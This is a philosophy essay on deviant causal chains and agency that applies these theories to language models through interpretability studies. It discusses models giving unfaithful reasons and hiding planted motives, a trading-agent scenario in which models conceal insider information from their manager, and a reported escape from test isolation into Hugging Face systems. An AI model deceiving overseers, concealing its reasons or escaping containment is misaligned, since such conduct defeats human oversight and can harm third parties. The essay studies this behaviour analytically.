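Hornsby and her opponents may share the mistaken assumption that if a person's mental states cause a movement, the person does not. Himmelreich develops this point by comparing the missing agent to an older worry about the mind, the exclusion problem. If you pick up a cup, we can say that you caused it to be in your hand, or that your wanting it did, or that the firing of neurons in your motor cortex did. Himmelreich treats these as descriptions at three levels. The exclusion problem depends on the principle that two distinct things at different levels cannot both cause the same effect.

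The missing agent raises the same problem one level up. The following claims cannot all be true if the principle is:

- Mental states cause the results of actions.
- Agents cause the results of actions.
- Agents are distinct from their mental states and belong to a different level.

Defenders of agent causation give up the claim that mental states are causes. On Himmelreich's reading, Velleman gives up the claim that agents are distinct from their mental states, since Velleman lets a desire play the agent's part. A third option is to deny that agents are causes, or to say that they are a different kind of cause. Fred Dretske distinguished what triggers an effect from what sets things up so that the trigger has that effect. When a visitor rings a doorbell, for example, the visitor triggers the ringing, but an electrician's wiring made that possible. Clarke once proposed a similar view, on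 which an agent causes her acting on some of her reasons rather than others, and those reasons cause her movement.

One can also reject the principle, as Goldman did in 1970 when he held that an agent and the agent's wants and beliefs may both cause an act. Karen Bennett argues that people accept the principle because they think of effects with two independent causes, like a man shot by two assassins at the same moment, and that causes at different levels are not like this. This seems the most promising reply to the passivity reading, and it agrees with Clarke's point that a person's causing something may consist in events. Himmelreich admits that the comparison leaves open what kind of thing an agent is, so it does not show that agents and mental states belong to different levels.

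An executive volition is one more mental state. If a person competes with her mental states as a cause, she competes with the volition too. If she does not, she was never missing, and no volition is needed to bring her back. Defenders of intrinsic volitions such as Ginet and McCann have another reply, because they reject the argument's assumption that a person is active only if she is a cause. They can say that a woman's volition, or the neurons involved in it, does all the causing of her arm's movement, and that she still acts because she wills. Lowe cannot give this reply, because he thinks that events never cause anything and that the woman herself causes her arm to rise. Like defenders of agent causation, he has to deny that her mental states are causes.

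## Deviant causation inside AI systems

Philosophers have had to invent their examples of deviant causal chains, because nobody can pause a climber and inspect the states that are loosening his grip. Researchers can do something like this with a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers, each working on the previous layer's results. It then uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token that might follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The activations therefore cause the output, since different numbers would have given different probabilities.

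Researchers can also change these numbers while the model is running and watch what happens to the output. In activation patching, they run the model on two texts and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. In steering, they add a fixed list of numbers to the activations. To find a list that represents a certain decision, they average the activations over examples in which the model made that decision (μ₊), average them again over examples in which it did not (μ₋), and subtract:

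*v = μ₊ − μ₋*

They then replace an activation *h* with *h + αv*, where α sets the strength of the push and a negative α reverses it. If the output changes, *v* can influence it, although a strong push may also cause effects that never occur when the model runs normally.

### The right files, wiped by accident

Suppose a user tells an AI agent, here a language model that can run commands on a computer, to free disk space. The agent's activations come to represent the goal of deleting the old backups. But some of these activations are too large for the software that runs the model, so it crashes, and as it restarts it launches a clean-up routine that happens to delete exactly the old backups. A second agent with the same goal writes a command to delete them, and the computer runs it. In both cases a representation of the goal caused the result it represents. The first agent resembles the nervous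 climber, and the second resembles a climber who lets go on purpose. This difference remains whether the goal belongs to the agent or to the user.

On the guidance view, the first agent did not delete the files, because it could not have corrected or stopped the deletion. If the user had written halfway through to say that one backup was still needed, the clean-up routine would have carried on. To show that the second agent did delete them, researchers would have to find a process that compares what is happening with the goal and changes course when they differ. They might not find one that works during the deletion itself, since a single command can wipe a folder before the model has produced another token, which makes the deletion as hard to guide as a deliberate blink. The agent can still guide the writing of the command, because it composes the command token by token and can amend it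 along the way.

A theory of executive volitions gives the same verdict for a different reason. The first agent had a goal, but no further state directed at issuing a particular command at that moment. To apply the theory to the second agent, researchers would have to find such a state between the goal and the command, and show that it directly caused the command. If such a state had itself overloaded the software, the case would be like that of the climber whose willing unnerves him, and the verdict would depend on whether the state caused the command "directly". That word is no easier to apply here, because in a model with 36 layers, a state in the tenth affects the output only through the 26 layers after it.

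Enç's appeal to function might help to say which routes are normal, with a model's training in place of evolution. Engineers adjust the model until its goals lead to suitable commands, and nobody adjusted it to make the software fail. But if the failure had occurred regularly during training and freed disk space each time, training would have reinforced it, and the failure would be hard to call a malfunction.

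For Ginet or McCann, the first agent acted only if an act of will occurred in it. If one occurred before the software failed, the agent acted, but the loss of the files was a matter of luck. To tell whether it acted, researchers would have to find an event that is an act by its own nature, and it is unclear what they should look for among the activations.

### A definition of intention from 2024

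Computer scientists have tried to define intention for AI systems without looking inside them. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, proposed roughly this:

*An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing that another action would also cause the outcome would make that other action just as good for the agent.*

For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Guaranteeing the car's destruction would not remove his reason for starting the fire, so he does not intend it. In the formal version, an agent follows a policy π and could have followed π̂ instead. The intended outcomes are the smallest set Y for which

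*expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ with Y fixed as π would have made it.*

Once the agent is guaranteed Y, it loses nothing by switching to π̂. Requiring the smallest set excludes side effects such as the car.

Ward and colleagues also gave a version that needs only behaviour. Researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the system acts differently. When a user asked OpenAI's model GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, it told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get an ambulance to the user. The test can give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French, but refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that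 GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how.

The definition does not exclude deviance. Ward and colleagues discuss a version of Chisholm's case of the murderous nephew in which the nephew, Louis, loses control of his car because he is nervous and runs over a pedestrian who is his uncle. They explain that Louis did not intend to run his uncle over because he did not know who the pedestrian was. But suppose Louis recognises his uncle, and the thought of killing him makes Louis lose control. Then ignorance cannot explain why he did not run his uncle over intentionally. The definition treats a decision as a single point and does not describe how the agent's reasons lead to it, so it does not distinguish a swerve that Louis chose from one that his nerves caused.

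The behavioural version also gives the wrong result for the disk-space agent. If the old backups were already gone, the agent would not represent the goal of deleting them, and the software would not fail. Its behaviour therefore changes when researchers fix the outcome in advance, so if we count the failure as something the agent does, it meets the test for intending to wipe the files in this way. However, Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from acting intentionally, and their definition presupposes that the agent has acted.

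### Binding an agent's state to its actions

Peacocke and Bishop's sensitivity condition does better. If the first agent had represented the goal of deleting the newest backups, the clean-up routine would still have deleted the old ones. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, tested something close to this condition on a large scale. The agents were language models working with records of reasons, memories and prohibitions. Jia measured whether an agent's action changed when the record that ought to decide it changed, and stayed the same when something irrelevant changed. The agent chose from six fixed responses, including taking option A, vetoing and deferring. Jia fixed the right choice before each trial and kept it out of the prompt, so a fluent explanation could not improve the score.

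Across 57,816 scored records from seven collections of texts, agents with structured records did better in every collection than agents that merely chose more randomly. Jia then tested four openly available models, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B. Removing the structured records lowered accuracy by about 55 percentage points on average, replacing the deciding context with that of a different event lowered it by about 90, and choosing actions at their usual frequencies, without seeing the context, lowered it by about 59. When Jia thoroughly removed the deciding information from the prompts of the largest Qwen model, accuracy fell from 99.8 to 3.7 per cent. A less thorough removal lowered accuracy by only about 4 points on average across the four models, presumably because the prompt still contained enough information to choose correctly.

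Jia also tested whether this kind of binding predicts success on a more realistic task. Six models read 300 real problem reports from software projects and tried to find the files that needed changing. Jia predicted their successes from ordinary information such as the model's identity and its confidence. The chance that this predictor ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure was 0.873, and adding a score for binding raised it to 0.935. This is a real improvement, but finding the right file is only the first step in repairing a program.

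Some of the dependence is less impressive than it looks from the figures. In one experiment, gpt-5.4-mini and qwen3-max chose correctly every time when they saw only the deciding record, but this record contained the code for the action. When Jia substituted a record from a different event, gpt-5.4-mini followed it in 95.8 per cent of cases and qwen3-max in 53.3 per cent. So an agent's actions can depend closely on a state unrelated to the case it is handling.

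Jia specifies that "causal" here refers to changes in the prompt and the records, not to mechanisms inside the model. The experiments therefore cannot reveal a deviant route between the two. A malfunction that tracked the records perfectly would score as well as a normal process. A single accident like the one on the disk would hardly affect an average over thousands of trials.

### Asking a model whether it meant a word

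Another approach is to ask the system whether it meant to do what it did. Lindsey (2026) tried this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025. Lindsey gave a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Instead of letting it answer, Lindsey filled in a random word such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. The models typically replied that it was an accident.

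Lindsey then added a list of numbers representing bread to the activations for the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then replied less often that the word was an accident. In the published examples it accepted the word and made up a story about why it had come to mind, though in the case of "bread" it then backed away from the story. Lindsey repeated the experiment with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and also inserted the numbers for an unrelated word to test whether any interference would have the same effect. Inserting the numbers for the forced word after that word, when the question came, did not have a similar effect. Among the Claude models, Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly.

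Lindsey concludes that the model's reply depends on an earlier state, and not only on working out afresh what it would probably have said, and the controls support this. Yet the model is wrong when it replies that it meant the word, because Lindsey put the word there and the inserted state had no part in producing it. The model is like a woman who was about to raise her arm when a friend lifted it, and who then claims to have raised it herself. It seems to treat a match between an earlier state and the output as enough to show that it meant the output, and deviant causal chains always provide such a match. If the disk-space agent judged itself this way, it would report that it had meant to wipe the files, which is the same report the agent that wrote the command would give.

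It is also uncertain whether the inserted state is an intention. Lindsey recorded the numbers when the model was about to talk about the concept, which makes it more plausible that they represent a plan to say the word. But they may represent only the idea of bread. Lindsey warns that the ability is "highly unreliable", and tested it with only one or a few wordings.

A follow-up paper, *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), examined when the comparison takes place. The researchers told Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to answer a question and then report whether somebody else had written the beginning of its answer. One question asked it to think of a food and describe it. The researchers let it answer freely, then replaced the activations stored for the question with ones from a request to describe haggis. The model then reported that somebody had tampered with the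 answer, though it had written the answer itself. This worked at some point in all eight topics they tried. They could also hide real tampering by making the stored activations match the inserted opening. In five topics, the model had given a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that somebody else had written the opening. After the change, the probability fell below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the other.

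The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, so the model must compare its answer with the stored state only when it has to give a verdict. A comparison made that late cannot correct the answer, which counts against guidance here.

G. and Lindsey found a separate process that operates while the model is writing. When someone else's opening departed from the topic the model would have chosen, the model's predictions for the rest of the answer became less certain. Steering its internal representation of surprise also changed how certain they were. So a mismatch has effects during the writing, but growing uncertainty is not the same as correcting course, just as a stumble might disturb a sleepwalker's next few steps without the sleepwalker correcting them.

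Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated another of Lindsey's tests, in which models report whether somebody has inserted a thought into their activations. Large open models could detect that something was wrong but could not reliably identify the inserted concept, and they tended to name common, concrete things such as an apple. A causal theorist needs to know which intention produced an action, and such reports are a poor guide to that.

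### Reasons that fit and reasons that operate

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning usually supports the answer, but this does not show that the model gave the answer because of it. Davidson made the same point about people such as Larry, whose wish for a soda fitted his trip to the barber but did not cause it.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) draws this distinction precisely for a simple case with a question *e₁*, a written step *e₂* and an answer. If the model reasons step by step, the answer depends on *e₂*, so changing *e₂* changes the answer accordingly. If it skips the written step, the answer depends only on *e₁*. When all the steps are correct, both kinds of model produce the same text, and only changing the step can tell them apart. *RFEval* (2026), a test for larger reasoning models, likewise requires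 that the reasoning be consistent with the answer and causally influence it.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, applied such a test to activations. They gave two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, puzzles with made-up names in which each fact led to the next, over two to six steps. While a model was writing out a step, they swapped in activations from a run in which that step had a different result. In the larger model, the final answer changed to the one that followed from the swapped step in 76.9 per cent of cases, compared with 11.3 per cent for swaps at a random place. In the smaller model the best rate was 54.8 per cent, and the rate fell from 68.4 per cent for two-step puzzles to 29.7 per cent for six-step ones.

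Most researchers instead edit the written text and check whether the answer changes to match. On the same puzzles, this older method gave 88.2 per cent for the larger model. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that it overstates how much the answer depends on the reasoning, since a model may simply reread the altered text. Their own method satisfies the sensitivity condition well, because the answer has to change in the particular way the content requires. But the puzzles are artificial, and written reasoning may matter either less or more in ordinary tasks.

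Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted reasons instead. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, which included Einstein in over 99 per cent of cases. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that told it to avoid Einstein, either because it hated humans or for a milder reason. When the planted reason was hatred, the expected name appeared, across 50 such questions, in only 26 per cent of the lists from DeepSeek-R1 and about 8 per cent of those from Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B. When asked why the name was missing, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the planted reason in 5.1 per cent of cases, Qwen3-235B in 17.9 per cent and Qwen3-8B in 1.0 per cent. The models usually gave a more respectable reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields.

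These explanations fit the lists but do not identify what caused them, much as Davidson's poisoner might sincerely claim the kinder motive. Each planted sentence contained both a reason and an instruction to leave the name out, so the experiment shows that the whole sentence changed the list, but not that the hatred did. Hatred and the milder reason worked about equally well in the larger Qwen model, which suggests that the instruction may have caused most of the effect. If so, a model that cited hatred of humans would also have given a reason that fits the list without explaining it.

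Models also fail to mention influences other than planted sentences. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open models exam questions with misleading hints. The models followed the hint in 10,506 cases, and in 11.8 per cent of these neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it.

The decision may even come before the reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model would use a tool or answer directly. A simple classifier could predict the choice with high accuracy from the activations of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B before either model had written any reasoning. Steering these activations changed the choice in up to 79 per cent of cases, though in one setting the figure stayed near 10 per cent. Steering in an unrelated direction changed nothing. For example, when a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and its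 only tool adjusted the volume, it explained that it could not play the song, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which steering changed a model's answer and the model then invented false premises to support the new one.

In other settings, decisions form late, as *Why2Speak* (2026) found by reading the activations of a model deciding whether to act or abstain. It read them a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model's reasoning and at the end. *Why2Speak* also points out that activations at the end may contain a copy of the reason the model has just written, so finding the reason there does not show that it was present beforehand.

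Changing a reason and watching the result is still a fallible way to find the operative reason, as Larry's case showed. A written step may have caused the model's answer even if the answer stays the same when researchers change the step, because the model could have reached that answer from the question alone. Researchers can get better evidence by also interfering with the route from the question to the answer, which nobody can do in Larry's case.

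### Testing the theories

These experiments are most useful to causal theorists, because they show that we can investigate which of two reasons operated in a particular system and how closely its output depends on what a state represents. None of them fully tests the guidance view, because none disturbs an action midway and checks whether the system corrects it. An easy way to do this would be to mark a file as needed after an agent has started deleting files one by one, and see whether the agent spares it. The experiments cannot decide which causal routes count as normal. Keil made the same point about neurophysiology.

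Researchers could also test for executive volitions. The state that Esakkiraja and colleagues found is a poor candidate because a long stretch of reasoning separates it from the action, whereas Moore's volition comes last. The late decision in *Why2Speak* looks more promising. Researchers could hold such a state fixed while changing the agent's goal. If the command stayed the same, the goal must work through that state, which would mean the state executes the goal. Bratman would still ask whether it is an intention, and researchers could address this by checking whether it constrains the agent's other plans.

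Interventions alone cannot identify intrinsic volitions. An intervention changes one event and reveals which others change with it, so it can only show what an event depends on and what depends on it. For Ginet, neither of these makes an event an act. If researchers found a pattern of activations that preceded every command, and could start or stop commands by changing it, Ginet could accept their findings and still ask whether the event seemed "actish" to its subject, and McCann could still ask whether it was spontaneous.

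A language model computes its activations from the text and from weights fixed in training, and chance normally enters only when the software picks a token. A volition among those activations would therefore have ordinary causes, so neither Lowe nor Ginet could call it free.

Asking the model would not help either. Lindsey changed what a model reported about its own intentions by altering its activations, and models learn how people talk about willing from human writing. For human action, Ginet can appeal to what each of us notices when we act, but we have no comparable evidence about whether a pattern of activations is an act.

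## Whether an AI system takes part in what it does

An AI agent that writes a command to delete old backups seems to do something, whereas an agent that wipes them because its software crashed does not. A sceptic may reply that neither does anything, because the command is also an effect of the agent's internal states. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts actions with "mechanically caused states of affairs", and one might easily count everything a computer produces as mechanically caused.

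Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, separates two questions: whether a particular piece of behaviour is something a system does or something that happens to it, and whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have mostly asked only the first, because nobody doubts that healthy adults can act. Wong points out that we could distinguish an output that a system has learned to produce from one caused by a faulty circuit without showing that the system is active in either case. So tests for deviance do not answer a sceptic who doubts that the system can act at all.

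### The same argument applied to people

The sceptic's argument has three steps:

1. A language model's internal states cause its outputs.
2. If a system's internal states cause something, the system does not do it.
3. So a language model does not do anything.

Step 2 is the passivity reading of the disappearing-agent objection, and it would rule out action by people as much as by machines. When a driver signals a turn, states of his brain cause his arm to rise, and earlier events caused those states. If the argument is sound, he does not signal. Most of us will conclude that step 2 is false. Anyone who still denies that language models act has to find something that people have and models lack.

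Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models are not morally responsible. Keshet thinks that an agent's states must mean something to the agent itself, and that the agent must be able to treat its actions as its own. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room is faulty, but it has not made a mistake, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. Someone who breaks a promise she intended to keep can recognise that she has failed. According to Keshet, a language model is like the thermometer, because nobody endorses or disowns the token that the software draws.

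Keshet is surely right that a random draw is not a choice. But the model computes the probabilities before the draw, and calling this computation a mapping from inputs to outputs does not show that reasons play no part in it. On Davidson's view of laws, even if a physiologist could calculate a woman's movements from the state of her nerves, it would not follow that she moves for no reason.

Keshet accepts that people may act freely even if causes determine what they do, as long as they respond to reasons, but denies that models respond to reasons. Experiments can partly test this. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane swapped a step in a model's reasoning, the answer usually changed to the one that followed from the new step. Keshet could reply that the model still did not recognise the step *as* a reason. Keshet also argues that models do not respond to reasons because training teaches them to predict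 the next token, not to state truths. However, Wong notes that developers also adjust chatbots using people's judgements of their answers. What a process selects for also does not determine what its products care about. For example, evolution favoured people who left descendants, but some people care more about chess than about having children.

Keshet's remaining claim is that a model's states mean nothing to the model. If true, this may well distinguish models from people, but the argument then no longer relies on the states being causes. The comparison with people therefore shows only that if language models do not act, this is not because their internal states cause their outputs.

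### What might make the difference

A causal theorist can say that people guide their movements by goals of their own. Some AI systems already do something similar. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message, correct the faulty line and repeat until the program works. By Frankfurt's standard this is purposive behaviour, but so is the widening of our pupils, which is not an action. The agent must guide the behaviour for it to be an action, and that seems to require that the goal be the agent's own.

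Wong describes a biological answer, on which a system's goals are its own if they arise from what it needs to do to keep itself going. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barandiaran and colleagues, who defend a view of this kind, counted bacteria as minimal agents but excluded artificial systems because they have no metabolism to maintain. On this view, a language model's goals are not its own. But this seems to be the wrong test for human goals. A hunger striker's goal works against her survival, yet it seems as much her own as any goal could be. Perhaps only a living thing can come to have such a goal, but that would need a separate argument.

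If the goal has to be an intention, whether an AI system takes part in what it does depends on whether it has intentions. On Daniel Dennett's view, we may attribute mental states to anything whose behaviour we can predict by doing so, and according to the encyclopedia there is no obvious obstacle to including machines. But most causal theorists require internal states that really represent the goal, and it is far from obvious that any AI system meets that requirement.

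Ginet's and McCann's theories don't settle whether an AI system takes part in what it does, because they give us no way to detect an act of will in a model. The random draw of a token is a poor candidate for an uncaused volition, because the software that makes the draw does not use the token's meaning, so the draw is not directed at doing anything. It would also be risky to exclude machines because their volitions would have causes, since ours presumably do too.

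To apply agent causation to AI, we would first have to know which lasting thing would be the agent. One set of weights can run thousands of conversations at once and play a different character in each. *The Artificial Self* argues that we can coherently draw the boundary around the model, a single running instance of it, or the persona it adopts. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, which he calls a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Even if we settled this, nobody has proposed a way to observe whether a thing has an irreducible power to cause. So we cannot use the theory to decide whether an AI system is an agent, and pointing to the causes inside a computer does not help, since human beings have causes inside them too.

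### Which motives could be a model's own

On the alienation reading, a more natural worry about language models is that their motives may not be their own. The same model can be a patient tutor in one conversation and a ruthless negotiator in the next because someone has told it to be.

In Velleman's account, the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays the agent's role. Training might give a model a similar disposition to compare the considerations on each side and follow the better ones. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) discusses the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that people judge their motives by asking what kind of person they want to be, and finds a rough counterpart in a method that trains models to follow written principles. But it concludes that Taylor's account does not fit AI, because a model has no desire of its own to be one kind of agent rather than another, and because producing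 an answer does not change its weights. The unchanged weights should not be a problem for Velleman's account, because his account only requires the motive to be at work when the agent acts.

Researchers could look for such a disposition by giving a system a good reason to do one thing and a strong push to do another. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that agents' activations contained information about their situation that did not always guide what they did. Yet changing the text of their reasoning, even by inserting a single suggested action, strongly changed which action they preferred. A bare suggestion is not a better reason, but this one appeared in the model's own reasoning, and a person might also give some weight to a stray thought that came up while she was deliberating.

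A user can also tell a model to play a gambler who ignores good advice, and it will then make a gambler's decisions. Whether it plays the gambler or his prudent friend, the model keeps a disposition to continue the text in a way that makes sense. This is close to Velleman's alternative suggestion, a desire to do what makes sense to oneself. It is hard to see how an instruction could remove this disposition, since instructions take effect through it. But the disposition is to make sense of whichever character is speaking, so it doesn't favor one character's decisions over the other's. Velleman's motive similarly didn't favor the apology over the insult.

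Bratman's self-governing policies have to last and to settle which desires count as reasons, but they do not have to be inescapable. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes language agents, which might contain such policies. In these systems, a larger program surrounds a language model and keeps files, in ordinary language, of the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The files might include a rule never to treat a user's impatience as a reason for skipping a safety check. If the agent consulted this rule for months and planned its work around it, the rule would meet much of what Bratman requires of a policy.

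Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that we can treat something as an agent only if we can tell it apart from its surroundings, we can identify it again later, and it remains reasonably consistent. They think four features of language models make this difficult: a model keeps no record from one call to the next, it may answer the same question differently each time, small changes of wording can change its answers greatly, and it deals with the world only through text. They doubt that memory files solve these problems, because adding a file does not change the model and only gives it a longer text. The model's next output may contradict the file, two agents may share one file, or one agent may switch between several.

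These are good reasons not to assume that a language agent will keep to its policies. But a man with amnesia who writes down his resolutions and reads them every morning can still govern himself by them if he acts on what he reads, even though the notebook does not change his brain much. Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that people vary too, and answer that a person continues to exist however anyone describes them, whereas a language agent's identity depends on text. This is a real difference, but it concerns what makes something the same agent, and Bratman could accept that lasting policies help to make someone the same agent.

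If an operator deletes the rule about impatience and writes the opposite, the agent will follow the new rule, and nothing in the file will prevent this. The amnesiac might notice that a line in his notebook sounds unlike him. A language model could do this only if its training had given it standing tendencies of its own. Many models do have some, as GPT-4's refusal to translate instructions for an explosive suggests. A tendency to give such requests no weight holds across all of a model's conversations, so it is a better candidate for Bratman's role than anything in a prompt. But it can fail, as Perrier and Bennett note, because people find wordings that get around it.

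A policy held as a trained tendency represents the standpoint of the model, while one held in a file represents that of a particular language agent. Keshet observes that a model may insist in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another. This counts against the model having a policy about promises, but not against Chalmers's quasi-agents having one, since each might be consistent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, require that an agent's history, adaptable repertoire and surroundings always shape its actions and goals, and that these in turn change all three. They judged that language models were not yet agents, but that language agents with memory and suitable tools might become agents.

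### An experiment on where an objective comes from

Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that a lie does not settle whose motives are at work, even though a liar wants something that the listener does not know about. Shkolnikov tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and recorded the probability each gave to the possible answers before any software picked one. The answer with the higher probability counted as the model's preference.

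Shkolnikov showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only that it was done. The text was the same in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and cannot have secretly settled on the third option in one run and the seventh in another. Yet when Shkolnikov asked which option it had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten. When the instructions stated the secret choice, the model assigned that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent. So a model may report an earlier decision that it never made, even if nobody has interfered with its activations as Lindsey did.

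In another test, a model read an equipment log and answered a factual question about it, such as whether the log recorded more than five warnings. The software could pick the false answer in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, but in those cases about one answer in five was false. Some of these false answers were ones the model had ranked lower, which makes them more like slips of the tongue than lies.

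The remaining experiments adapted a scenario that Scheurer and colleagues gave to GPT-4 in 2023. The model plays Alpha, a trading system that has received a confidential tip about a merger and bought shares. Its manager, Amy, asks whether it had inside information. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not already know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The effect depended heavily on how Shkolnikov phrased the question. With a positive phrasing it was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, and with a negative one it was 8 and 1. Still, whether an answer could mislead Amy affected the models' preference for it, as a causal theorist would expect of a lie. A follow-up experiment did not establish that this effect came from how the models represented what Amy would believe.

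Shkolnikov then looked for the aim behind the concealment. Telling Alpha to maximise returns increased concealment when hiding the tip protected the gains. It also increased concealment, though by less, when hiding the tip would forfeit them, so the stated aim cannot be the whole explanation. In a further version, the instructions said that Alpha was fictional and that the model would receive a score of its own. Both Alpha's profits and the model's score influenced the answers, but the score had more influence (about 6 points against 1 for Gemma and 11 against 3 for Qwen). This does not reveal the actor behind the character, since Shkolnikov had supplied that objective too. Both comparisons are exploratory, because the models did not reliably register Alpha's payoffs.

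Finally, Shkolnikov compared two sets of instructions. Both gave Alpha a motive for hiding the tip, but one also told it how to hide it, by describing the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. When the models reasoned first, and Shkolnikov cut off their reasoning before it gave away the answer, the increase was about 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen. Shkolnikov had not preregistered this experiment. It is also unclear how much it shows about where strategies come from, since employees would presumably also lie more often if their instructions included the lie than if they only stood to gain from one. Shkolnikov does not claim that models cannot work out a deceptive strategy themselves.

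### Whether the origin matters

Shkolnikov defines agency as "behavior driven by an objective belonging to the system itself" and compares this to Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely fits an action and the reason for which someone acts. On this definition, none of the experiments establishes agency. The deceptive objective may have come from the prompt or from training, and either would explain the behaviour without the model having an objective of its own.

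Davidson's distinction does not support the demand for an independent origin, because it concerns whether a reason caused the action, not what caused the reason. If Larry went to the barber because an advertisement made him want a haircut, he still went because he wanted one. Shkolnikov also writes that agency requires evidence that an objective "actually organizes" the system's behaviour, and an objective from a prompt could meet that condition.

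The demand for an independent origin would also exclude people. Genes, upbringing and circumstances can in principle explain a person's motives, and then we need no further objective to explain what the person does. Shkolnikov allows that bacteria and the Venus flytrap may have agency, because their surroundings do not fully specify their internal states. But a prompt does not fully specify a model's state either, because the state also depends on the weights. If we trace the weights back to training, we should also trace the flytrap's state back to its ancestors.

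Shkolnikov could answer that engineers deliberately gave the model its objectives, whereas nobody designed the flytrap. Buckareff similarly distinguished ordinary causes from people who intervene to get the result they want. But parents also deliberately raise their children to be honest, and an honest adult does not merely carry out her parents' plan. Her present ability to weigh honesty against other things she cares about seems to be what matters.

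Shkolnikov gives the example of someone who reads out a misleading script that another person wrote. A reader who doesn't understand the script is not lying, but one who understands it and reads it *in order to* mislead the listener is lying, even though the strategy was someone else's. A motive may also come from within a person and still be alien to them, as the addict's craving is. So where an objective came from does not settle whether it is the agent's own.

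It would be more useful to ask what an objective does once a system has it. Shkolnikov suggests removing the instructions and the surrounding program, and attributes the objective to them if the system then stops pursuing it. This is a reasonable test of whether an objective lasts, but an employee who stops selling insurance when he leaves the company was still selling it himself. Bratman would also ask whether the objective can conflict with the system's standing policies, and which prevails when it does.

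In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shkolnikov counts this as strong evidence that such systems are capable and hard to control, but not that they have malicious or deceptive agency, because the test supplied the objective and the surrounding program kept them working on it. But if an employer tells a salesman to win a contract and he bribes an official, he cannot say that the bribe was his employer's objective. The test may likewise have set the goal but not the means. To decide whether the models took part in the break-in as more than instruments, we would need to know whether anything in them counted against breaking in, and whether they would have stopped if it had weighed more.
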